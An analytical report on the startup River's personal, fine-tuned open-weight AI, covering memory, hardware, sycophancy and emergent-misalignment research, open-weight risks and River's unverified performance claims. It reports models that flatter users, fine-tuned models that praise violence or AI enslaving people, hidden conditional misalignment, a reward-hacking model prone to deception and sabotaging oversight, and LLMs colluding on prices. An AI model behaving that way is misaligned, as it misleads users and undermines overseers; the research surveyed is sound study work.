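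People also change. After a programmer moves to a company with different coding rules, their agent might have 900 examples from the old job and 50 from the new one. Training that weights them equally will favour the old rules. Giving recent examples more weight helps, but it leaves even less data to learn from. If the agent uses notes instead, the programmer can just replace one line.

Models can have trouble with changing preferences in written form as well. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), by Bowen Jiang and colleagues, tested models on more than 180 long, simulated conversation histories in which a person's tastes and circumstances changed. The models had to choose the reply that suited the person's current situation. Leading models of early 2025, such as GPT-4.1, were right only about half the time. Current models are much stronger, and OpenAI's newer figures suggest progress on this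 kind of task, so the result is better evidence of the problem's difficulty than of how well today's assistants perform.

For now, the evidence favours storing facts and explicit preferences in notes and searchable files, and using an adapter for style or skills when the person has plenty of examples. Constantly updating the weights of one person's model is the least proven of the three methods, but it would most clearly distinguish River from ChatGPT or Claude.

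### What can run at home

A model's weights have to fit in a machine's fast memory if it is to run at a useful speed. The space they need is:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often round weights to 4 bits for home use, which usually costs a little accuracy. A 35-billion-parameter model, the smallest size the River API offers, then takes 17.5 gigabytes. A 1-trillion-parameter model, the largest, takes 500 gigabytes. Machines of the kind on sale in 2026 compare as follows:

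| Machine | Memory | 35 billion weights | 1 trillion weights |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090 graphics card | 32 GB | Fits | Far too large |
| Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop computer | 128 GB | Fits easily | Far too large |
| PC with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 chip | Up to 128 GB | Fits easily | Far too large |
| Apple Mac Studio, largest version at its 2025 launch | 512 GB | Fits easily | Leaves almost no working memory |

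Sber (2026), a Russian bank that develops AI models, says its new 37-billion-parameter model can run on one or two graphics cards or even a standard laptop. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take 18.5 gigabytes of memory, but many laptops have only 16 gigabytes and phones have even less.

The model also needs working memory for the text it is reading. Most language models store two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token at each layer. A model with 48 layers that stores 1,024 numbers in each list at two bytes apiece uses about 0.2 megabytes per token, so 100,000 tokens of emails and notes take up nearly 20 gigabytes, more than the weights. Newer designs, including Sber's model, compress this data heavily, but its size still matters for a personal agent, which is supposed to have a lot of background about its owner.

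Speed depends largely on how fast the machine can read the weights. The Qwen model in River's example has 35 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token, or 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The DGX Spark can read 273 gigabytes a second, which allows at most about 180 tokens a second for one user. In practice it will be slower, but still faster than people read. An ordinary model of the same size, which uses every weight for each token, could generate at most about 16 tokens a second.

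Two Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each can run a trillion-parameter model together, as Apple's Awni Hannun showed with Kimi K2 in July 2025. The pair cost about $19,000 at launch. Some firms and enthusiasts would pay that, but it is far too expensive for an AI meant for every person.

Many everyday requests don't need such a large model. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Jon Saad-Falcon, Avanika Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models small enough for local machines and found that the models could correctly answer 88.7% of single-question chat and reasoning requests. AMD's *OpenJarvis* (2026) describes a free software framework that builds on this finding. It runs personal agents entirely on local devices and improves them using records of their past work. People who are comfortable with such tools can already try a version of what River promises. But an agent's work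 consists of many steps. If a model got each step right 88.7% of the time and its errors were independent, it would finish ten steps without a mistake only 30% of the time.

Some training can happen at home too. The small adapter in the email example needs a few gigabytes beyond the base model, and a good desktop machine could probably process its 1.2 million tokens in less than a night. Reinforcement learning would take much longer. The run in River's example generates 500 million tokens, which would take 58 days at 100 tokens a second. A home machine can go several times faster by generating many attempts at once, but the run would still take days, while River says it needs 15 to 20 minutes.

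Data centres will therefore still have to train the base models, do the heavier reinforcement learning and, for most people, run the largest models. River could keep a small model at home and send difficult requests to a large one in a data centre. The owner's data would then leave the house with each difficult request, and the large model couldn't use the personal adapter, which fits only the small one.

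## Is an AI that serves one person aligned?

River's launch essay also claims that a fully personal AI will be safe. It describes an AI that knows a person, understands their goals and can be trusted to act on their behalf, and calls such a system "by definition, highly aligned".

The definition assumes that the agent can be trusted, but making it trustworthy is the hard part. Knowing someone well is not enough, since a fraudster may study a victim for months. River has described ways for an agent to learn about its owner, but the agent may still act badly on what it knows.

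Nobody has a reliable way to rule this out. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, told 80,000 Hours that people know how to build ever more powerful machines but not how to guarantee that those machines steer the world towards good futures. Harms is more pessimistic than most AI researchers, but this point is widely accepted. Developers can train and test a model at length and still be unable to prove how it will behave in a new situation.

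River can reply that people who control their own model have less to fear from a provider's interests. The provider of a closed assistant may want its users to chat for longer, buy something or avoid a topic that embarrasses the company. But training can also give a model bad habits that nobody intended, and those stay in the weights no matter who owns the model.

The answer also depends on what "aligned" means. In the Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021*, Shah, a safety researcher, says he usually counts something as an alignment failure only if the AI system does what its designers did not intend. Deliberately using a working system to cause harm is then a different problem. River's definition is similar, but with the owner in place of the designer. By that definition, an agent that skilfully helps its owner cheat a neighbour is highly aligned.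 An agent is safe only if it does what its owner wants, the result is good for the owner, and the result is safe for everyone else.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them when they ought to hear something else. People often enjoy it, so it is a good test of whether giving users what they want is good for them.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other forum users had voted that these posters were in the wrong, but on average the models said they were not in 51% of cases.

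The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves as 25% more in the right, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But they rated its answers as 9% better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The other experiment, which used imagined conflicts, found larger effects on people's judgment. Both experiments measured only what people said immediately afterwards.

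This is awkward for a company that wants agents to learn from their owners' reactions. Someone who welcomes praise and rejects criticism will train an agent to flatter, and may trust it more for doing so. OpenAI had this problem on a large scale in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and said this had probably weakened the part that kept flattery in check.

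Personal information can have a similar effect without any training. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 American students, who made 90 requests each on average. The researchers asked five models for advice on ten conflicts in which the person asking had been in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the person was wrong. Each model answered without any personal information, with a student's full chat history, and with a short memory profile drawn from that history.

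| Model | Sycophantic answers without personal information | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

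The profile contained less information than the chats, but it had a larger effect on three of the models. It came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the personal details. If so, a developer could reduce the problem by changing the instruction while still giving the model information about its user.

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tested newer models in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented people, each containing a claim that the researchers had already assessed. This let them count only inappropriate agreement, without penalising a model for agreeing with something true. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the person just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The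 increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, so the increase came from personal content and not just from a longer prompt. The increase was also much smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out when a task requires correcting facts, which would be easy for software that keeps its notes as text.

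The benchmark *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more alarming figure, a median failure rate of 97% for flattery across 18 models. It paired neutral questions with sets of 4 to 16 stored memories, some of which revealed the user's beliefs or identity. The researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so this is not the rate in ordinary use. In a check on five models without memories, the rate was about 30%, which suggests that the memories caused most of the failures. The benchmark also tested whether memories affected answers to unrelated questions, and the median failure rate on that test was 53%.

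These tests all put personal information in the prompt, whereas River also wants feedback to change the weights. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closer to that by training a small Llama model with reinforcement learning. A second model scored the answers against written criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some criteria accidentally rewarded agreement. For example, the criteria for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong about the facts. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to promote these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained towards their opposites. The effect was small, and the researchers had picked 20 values likely to produce it. Twenty randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

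The same researchers found that people don't consistently reward flattery. In three collections of human ratings, the preferred answer was only slightly more agreeable on average than the rejected one, and the agreement was often justified. The exception most relevant to River is Chatbot Arena, where people rate answers to their own questions. When a user had made a false moral or interpersonal claim, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by 23 points. In a collection from annotators in five countries, the margin was slightly negative. People may tolerate flattery less when it is directed at someone else.

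The results for GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus show that a model can have personal information without becoming much more flattering. River's customers, however, start from open-weight models and retrain them. A personal agent should make it easy for its owner to ask for blunt criticism, and it would then have to keep giving that criticism even when the owner would rather hear something else.

### Emergent misalignment

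Flattery is a predictable result of training on approval, but training can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the task.

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered this in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The user had not asked for the flaws, and the answers did not mention them. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly or what it would wish for. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some recommended violence or said that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

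In a control experiment, the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, but the model behaved normally on the same questions. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the examples imply about the answerer's character, not only on the code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result and found that it also occurred outside code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, so a quick look through the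 training data might not reveal the danger. Models trained on correct answers in the same fields did not become misaligned.

The same team also produced the effect with reinforcement learning by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. Some of its written reasoning then described the model as having a "bad boy" persona.

That fits the leading explanation. A language model learns from its original training text how different kinds of people write, including liars and fictional villains. Fine-tuning on bad car advice could teach it hundreds of separate falsehoods about cars, or it could make the model behave more like a character who gives bad advice in general. The second may require a smaller change to the weights, and it affects the model's answers on every subject.

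Wang and colleagues tested this by looking at GPT-4o's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text. They used a second neural network to break these down into 2.1 million patterns and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. They called the most influential one a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

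Later work supports this account in open-weight models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four of them. They searched a million web documents for text associated with these patterns and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a small group of persona-related patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking the same number of random patterns left it at 27.5%. Other researchers attribute the effect to the intentions the data implies or to properties of the training process, and these explanations may partly overlap.

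In tests by Wang and colleagues, 200 ordinary, harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that some remedies only hide the problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% good chat answers. Under 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 25% when the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled code. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good chat answers also still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the code. Someone could therefore test a personal agent with everyday questions and find nothing wrong, even though it misbehaves in the work it was trained to do.

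The evidence closest to River's product comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They used LoRA to fine-tune eight open-weight models on 13 collections of data known to cause emergent misalignment. They then tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. For each behaviour they calculated:

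Δ = (r′ − r) ÷ (1 − r)

Here r is how often the original model behaved badly, and r′ is how often the fine-tuned model did. A model that goes from 20% to 60% has moved halfway to the worst possible result, 100%, so its Δ is 0.5. Deception rose in every model, but the average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, which had also lost some general ability, to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with Gemma-4-31B at 0.079.

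The two newest models were the least affected, which is encouraging for River because its example uses another recent Qwen model. But Domingues and colleagues point out that Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design and that LoRA left much of it unchanged. They also trained each model only once on each collection. These results are therefore not enough to conclude that recent models are immune.

Most of River's customers will not train on deliberately bad answers. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned models on good answers to the same questions and saw almost no increase in bad behaviour. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. Reinforcement learning may be riskier. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, a model learned to exploit flaws in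 the scoring of real programming tasks. It did not become broadly misaligned, but it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. River's customers write their own scoring programs, and many of those will have flaws.

Fine-tuning can also weaken the safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, even when nobody intends it. The sensible precaution is to retest the model whenever its weights change, which a business that trains once a month can do. For an agent that learns every night, generating ten answers to each of the 3,202 questions used by Domingues and colleagues would take about 9.6 million tokens a night, at 300 tokens an answer. At $2 per million tokens, that would cost $19 before grading, compared with $2.40 to train the adapter on 2,000 emails. River would need much cheaper tests, or an agent that changes less often.

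### Harm to other people

Even if an agent does exactly what its owner wants and is good for its owner, it can still harm other people. The owner may want to harass a former partner or deceive a customer, and a faithful agent makes that easier. Or the owner may mean no harm but not think about others. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or their point of view.

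Agents that each serve a different person can also create problems that none of their owners intended. Suppose a clinic has 100 appointments for 60 patients, and each patient's agent tries to book three so that its owner can choose the most convenient one and cancel the others later. The first 33 agents take 99 appointments, leaving one for the other 27 patients. People could do this without AI, but few would bother, and an agent can do it in seconds.

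*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues (2025), divides the failures in such cases into miscoordination, in which agents with compatible goals fail to work together; conflict, in which their goals differ; and collusion, in which agents cooperate against the interests of others. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Although nobody had told them to collude, the models soon settled on prices above the competitive level, which benefited their firms at the customers' expense.

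A defender of River can point out that people have always had conflicting interests and manage them through laws, contracts and manners. A lawyer serves one client, and courts work better because both sides have one. But a lawyer must not lie to the court and can lose the right to practise. Lawyers also cost money, which limits how many disputes people start. If a personal agent can write a thousand plausible complaints overnight, institutions that relied on the effort of writing complaints to keep their number down will need another limit.

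### Personalization within limits

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2024) propose a compromise in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals*. They accept much of River's case. Personalization can make models more useful, give people more choice, and better represent groups whose values a standard model ignores. They also warn of dependence, loss of privacy, political polarization and malicious use.

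They suggest three levels of control. Governments would set limits that apply to every model, such as a ban on helping with serious crimes. The company that provides a model could add its own rules. Users could then adapt the model as they liked within both sets of limits. A user might make an agent blunt, religious or partisan, but could not make it help with fraud. This does not settle who decides the outer limits, and governments differ widely in what they forbid.

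The middle level is easiest to enforce when the provider runs the model. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, for example, require customers and their users to follow its usage policy, and the company can cut off a customer who breaks it. River is in a similar position while its customers train and run models on its service. It would lose much of this control as it fulfilled its promise of ownership and customers ran models on their own devices at home. River could build restrictions into the weights, but the owner could retrain the model to remove them, and River could not see what the owner was doing. Governments could still punish people for the harm they caused, but usually only after it happened.

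As of early December 2026, River does not appear to have published a safety policy, usage rules or safety test results. This is surprising because its founder said when he left xAI that he would fund safety research. River may have private rules and tests, and a new business service might reasonably rely at first on the safety training of the models it offers. But its customers retrain those models, and the experiments on emergent misalignment show why tests of the original model cannot establish how the retrained version will behave. Babuschkin does not seem to have published a later defence of the claim that personal AI is aligned by definition.

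### Who should control AI

River's stronger safety argument does not depend on its definition of alignment. Babuschkin told General Catalyst that he had always wanted diversity in AI, and that one large company must not control everything and decide "what you're allowed to do". If a few companies choose the values of models that billions of people use, their mistakes reach everyone at once. The line that an xAI employee added to Grok's instructions in February 2025 affected every user, but it would have affected only one person if it had been added to a model which that person owned.

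Nobody knows which values are right, either. The philosopher Will MacAskill argued in a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin that people understand too little about the best possible future to aim directly for it, and that making today's best guesses permanent could lock in errors nobody can see yet. If many people train their models differently, some people may notice what others have missed.

Whoever controls AI could also use it to control people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone who seizes power has so far needed soldiers and officials willing to obey. AI systems that can do those jobs would remove this check, especially if they were secretly loyal to one leader. This resembles the argument that people lose influence once nobody needs their work. River's plan would leave at least some capable AI outside the control of anyone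 trying to seize power.

Wide access has its own dangers. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argue that some future models may be too dangerous to release. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, and its maker cannot recall the copies if a serious danger is discovered later. If a billion people had such a model and one in a million wanted to use it for mass harm, that would be a thousand people. Most would fail, but for some kinds of harm, such as an engineered disease, a single success could be disastrous.

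Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that how serious this is depends on what the model adds compared with what people can already do using search engines, closed models and other tools. They found that most studies of misuse had not made this comparison well enough to show how much extra risk open models create. They also count letting more people decide what behaviour is acceptable as a benefit of open models, which is close to River's argument.

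Babuschkin told General Catalyst that open models would come very close to closed ones in 2026 and might one day surpass them, which makes the extra risk harder to dismiss. An open model that matches the best closed ones would be a real counterweight to the large laboratories, but it would also put those models' most dangerous abilities within everyone's reach. One that lags well behind does little to balance the laboratories' power, and it adds little danger because criminals can often get something better elsewhere.

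Some proposals fall between leaving AI in one company's hands and giving it to everybody. MacAskill thinks a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor. That would spread power among governments without giving the weights to every citizen. Seger and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, so researchers can look for dangers before the weights become public. Either approach could leave people free to own models whose abilities are well understood, which would be enough for much of what River wants a personal agent to do.

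If River trains its own models, it will face this choice too, because Babuschkin wants to give away their weights. River has not said what it would test for before a release, or what result would lead it to keep a model private.

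## What the company had shown by December 2026

The evidence of how well River's product works comes mainly from River's own claims about speed and cost, other companies' tests of the same approach, and the revenue River announced in November. The $1.1 billion financing that General Catalyst and AMP PBC led in August 2026 adds little to that evidence.

### River's performance claims

| Date | Claim | Task | Compared with | Published method |
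|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | A complex reinforcement-learning run takes 15 to 20 minutes | None named | Nothing named | None |
| August 2026 | It costs two to four times less than closed alternatives | None named | No product named | None |
| October 2026 | Tuned open-weight models beat closed ones at under 1% of the cost | Included writing database queries | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | Apparently none |

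The Next Web pointed out in August that nobody had independently tested River's claims. No independent test appears to have become public since.

It isn't clear what takes 15 to 20 minutes. River AI wrote in its press release that a company can "complete" a training run in that time, but on the same day Babuschkin told General Catalyst that with a coding agent "we can implement" one in that time. Implementing a run means writing the program that controls it, and the training might then take hours or days. Babuschkin's version is easier to believe for a large run, because finishing one that quickly would require so many chips. If he was right, River has saved engineers a lot of programming but has published no figure for how long the training takes.

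The August cost claim is just as vague, because "closed-source alternatives" could mean paying the maker of a closed model to fine-tune it or using a closed model without fine-tuning it. A fair comparison would include different costs in each case.

The October claim is bolder than the August one and mentions competitors by name. A model that costs under 1% as much is more than 100 times cheaper, while the August claim was two to four times cheaper. Both claims could be true if the August one was about training and the October one about running the finished model.

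ModelIndex's *River API Pricing* (2026) shows that on 10 November River charged 12 cents per million input tokens and 48 cents per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model. By this rough measure, the model would cost less than 1% as much as a closed model only if the closed model cost more than $48 per million output tokens, assuming both wrote equally long answers.

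But the answers may differ in length. A tuned model might write a database query in 500 tokens, which would cost $0.00024. A closed model that charged $10 per million tokens and reasoned for 5,000 tokens first would cost $0.05, so the tuned model would cost about 0.5% as much. River's figure is therefore possible for tasks with short answers, especially if River set the closed models to reason at length. It is harder to reach for tasks that involve reading long documents, because the tuned model has to read them too.

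ModelIndex found a lower price elsewhere for each of the four models River offered. It also gave River an average uptime of 54.4%, which would be very poor for a business service. Babuschkin had told General Catalyst that early users found the API reliable. ModelIndex had no speed measurements for River and did not explain its uptime figure, so neither that figure nor Babuschkin's claim is strong evidence of how reliable the API was.

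### Bridgewater's financial judgments

Bridgewater's project with Thinking Machines is much better documented than River's claims. The two companies tuned Qwen3-235B for six small tasks from an investor's day, such as deciding whether a central bank document contained a sign of where interest rates were going. In their own test, the tuned model was 84.7% accurate and the best closed model was 78.2% accurate, so the tuned model made about 30% fewer mistakes. According to The Decoder, the researchers had decided they needed at least 80% accuracy to trust a model with this work, so the difference mattered in practice.

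With a basic prompt, closed models were right only about half the time. Their accuracy rose to the mid-70s without any training when experts wrote the instructions and divided the documents into three clearer categories. A company in Bridgewater's position should probably try this first, because it costs much less than tuning a model and may be enough.

The nearly fourteenfold saving was in running costs only. It did not include the cost of training, labelling the documents or correcting the labels.

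### Database queries

Programs use SQL to retrieve information from databases. Writing SQL queries suits reinforcement learning because a computer can run a model's query and compare the result with the correct one. Several organisations have published results on this task that give context for River's October claim.

Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* describes a tuned version of Kimi K2.6 that correctly answered 88.55% of the questions on an expert-checked version of BIRD, a standard SQL test. The model beat two strong closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5. The researchers concluded that errors in the usual training data had limited the performance of models trained on it. They also trained Qwen3-235B on corrected and uncorrected data, and the corrected data gave better results on two other SQL collections.

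Snowflake's *Arctic-Text2SQL-R2* (2026) presents a small model that the data company trained for its customers' databases. Snowflake warns about queries that run without an error but are slightly wrong. For example, a query for last year's sales might include cancelled orders, and the total would still look reasonable. General models are more likely to make such mistakes when they don't know how a company organises its data, so training on that company's data could help a lot.

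These results make it quite plausible that River's customers could beat a leading closed model at SQL, but they don't show that customers would need an open model to do it. Bastian (2026), in *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*, reported that Google had specialized one of its closed models for the task. That model scored 80.04% on the standard BIRD test, against about 72.8% for GPT-5.5 and 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Google's score isn't directly comparable with the 88.55%, because Thinking Machines used the corrected version of the test.

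### Noeri's eight tests

The widest set of results comes from Noeri, a competitor that also tells customers to own their AI. Its paper *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (23 November 2026) compares Noeri's systems with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol on eight collections of professional tasks. Other organisations wrote the collections, but Noeri chose them and ran the tests.

The table gives each system's highest score, with the cost per task in brackets. Scoring differs between tests. In law, business operations and workflow automation, for example, a system gets credit only if it meets every requirement of a task.

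| Field | Noeri | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Finance and law | 66.0% ($0.13) | 55.4% ($0.52) | 40.2% ($0.06) |
| Business operations | 50.4% ($0.02) | 35.8% ($0.39) | 22.0% ($0.04) |
| Law | 40.5% ($0.92) | 18.5% ($6.40) | 7.7% ($1.29) |
| Workflow automation | 67.8% ($0.49) | 56.0% ($0.35) | 48.9% ($0.15) |
| Healthcare | 66.1% ($0.02) | 59.2% ($0.07) | 61.0% ($0.01) |
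| Drug discovery | 75.7% ($0.30) | 74.8% ($0.58) | 75.8% ($0.42) |
| Biology research | 80.0% ($0.08) | 70.3% ($0.54) | 81.4% ($0.13) |
| Medical records | 79.9% ($0.02) | 79.9% ($0.15) | 73.5% ($0.07) |

Noeri had the highest score in the first five fields and was level with the best closed model, or very slightly behind it, in the other three. Its lead in law is far too large to be explained by chance, but its lead in healthcare, the least certain of the five, could be. That lead is 5.1 points, and each of the two scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

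On the law tasks, Noeri's specialized system cost about $2.28 for each task it got completely right, compared with $34.59 for Claude Opus 5.5. But Noeri's system still failed about six tasks in ten, and a law firm would have to pay someone to find out which ones, which could easily cost more than the model.

Noeri uses more than fine-tuning, so not all of its results are evidence for what River sells. Without Noeri, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 48.7% on the finance and law test, already well ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol. With Noeri, it scored 66.0%, and the cost per task rose from about 2 cents to 13 cents.

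Noeri says it chose competitors that most teams use, but OpenAI and Anthropic both sell stronger models. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra on the same day as Sol, six days before Noeri published. OpenAI says that on a related version of the legal test, Astra passed more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at about a sixth of the cost. A configuration of Astra for lawyers did better still. Since the makers of closed models can specialize too, the more useful comparison for a customer is between a tuned model and the best product on sale for the job.

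### What tuning costs

Noeri's costs per task appear to cover only running the finished systems, not the work of improving them beforehand. Whether tuning saves money depends on how often the customer will use the result:

tasks needed to break even = cost of tuning ÷ saving per task

If tuning costs $50,000, including staff time, Noeri's legal system would pay for itself after roughly 9,100 tasks, because it saves about $5.48 a task compared with the best version of Claude Opus 5.5. In medical records the saving is only about 13 cents a task, so recovering the same cost would take nearly 400,000 tasks. A hospital group might have that many records to process, but a small clinic would not.

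Even counting only running costs, Noeri's savings are smaller than River claims. In the five fields where Noeri did best, its cheapest version that still beat Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 4% to 14% as much as the best-scoring version of Opus. River may have chosen a task with shorter answers or a smaller model, but nobody outside the company can check because it hasn't published its method.

Closed models are also getting cheaper, and the comparison River made in October was out of date within weeks. According to IBTimes UK, GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. If River's tuned model had cost exactly 1% as much as GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra brought the same saving on River's task, the tuned model would still be very cheap, but it would now cost more than 3% as much as its closed competitor.

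A low price per token can also mislead. The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America’s Most Powerful Open-Weight AI* describes a study of 6,800 tasks in which cheaper models cost more than expensive ones on a third of the tasks, because they took longer and sometimes failed. Training a model for its task should reduce this problem, and a customer can check whether it does by measuring the cost per correct result.

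### Specialized tasks and general assistants

These tests make a good case for tuning a model when a company does one kind of task very often and can tell whether the result is right. The sellers ran most of the tests, which is a reason to discount the exact figures. But several groups got similar results with different models and tasks, so the basic effect is probably real.

The tests provide much less evidence about a general assistant. Noeri reports that its systems also do well on tasks they have not seen, which means they have learned more than a list of answers. But those tasks resemble the ones Noeri used to improve those systems. It also built a separate system for each use, so the table doesn't describe one assistant that is good at all eight.

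A personal agent might have to book a train, check a tax form and help with a difficult letter in the same morning. Its owner has done some of these things only once or twice, and often can't say exactly what a perfect result would be. A closed model has an advantage because its maker trained it on a huge variety of tasks. Tuning an open-weight model for one task doesn't improve it at the others, and can make it worse at them.

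None of these groups tested a model that had learned from one person. A useful test would give the same people a tuned model and a leading closed assistant with access to their notes, hide which was which, and have them use both for several weeks of ordinary work. River does not appear to have published anything like this.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The quality of the base model matters most for a general assistant, since tuning can't make up for the model's weaknesses in every area. Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. He put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. He based both estimates on scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests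 AI models.

Results on individual tasks can differ widely from an average like this. PYMNTS reported in November that Kimi K3.1 Pro had beaten GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. This suggests that a good open-weight model could beat GPT-6 Astra on one task, as River said its tuned models had done, without River's help. GPT-6 Astra also wasn't the top closed model on every measure. When the model came out in September, the software developer Simon Willison quoted Artificial Analysis as scoring it at 61 on a general index, five points below Claude Fable 5.1.

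The leading open-weight models are Chinese, despite large American investments. Reflection AI, an American startup, introduced its model Beam in October. The reinforcement-learning stage of Beam's training took four weeks on about 10,500 advanced Nvidia chips. Beam scored 80.1 on a test of command-line work, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 90.6. On a harder test of software engineering, Beam scored 29.8 points lower than the DeepSeek model.

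River has a commercial reason to use Chinese models, even though Babuschkin wants America to have much better ones. All four models that ModelIndex listed for River in November came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. River hopes to train its own models, but it would compete with organisations that have years of experience and release new models every few months.

River's customers could tune American models instead. NVIDIA (2026), which has invested in River, released an open model with 120 billion weights in October and said that Scale AI, Ramp and AI21 had adapted it to their own work. It reported gains that included running costs 40 times lower and accuracy 40% higher. These are headline results from a company that sells the chips, but they suggest a model doesn't have to lead the general rankings to be a good starting point for a specialized one.

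### Revenue and customers

In November 2026, River announced an annualized run rate of $100 million, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. That is a pace of about $8.3 million a month, and River had actually earned less than $100 million. If its monthly revenue had risen steadily from nothing in June to $8.3 million in November, it would have earned about $25 million in total. River's target for the end of the year was a run rate of $200 million, which would require doubling the monthly pace to about $16.7 million.

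This is very fast growth for a seven-month-old company, and it is the best sign so far that businesses want what River sells. But a run rate can overstate recurring revenue, particularly when a company is new. A one-time $2 million setup fee would add $24 million to the run rate if River counted it as monthly revenue.

The amount also suggests River has some large customers. River would have to sell more than 8,000 training runs a month at $1,000 each, the price in its example, to earn $8.3 million from training alone. Much of the money seems more likely to come from bigger contracts and customers who run their models all day.

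River said that part of the revenue came from installations on customers' own machines. With these, a bank or hospital could train a model without sending its records to another company, and its system would keep working if River's hosted service went down. This is much closer to the ownership River promises than the hosted service is. Depending on the contract, though, a customer may still need River's software, and the right to keep using it, to run the model.

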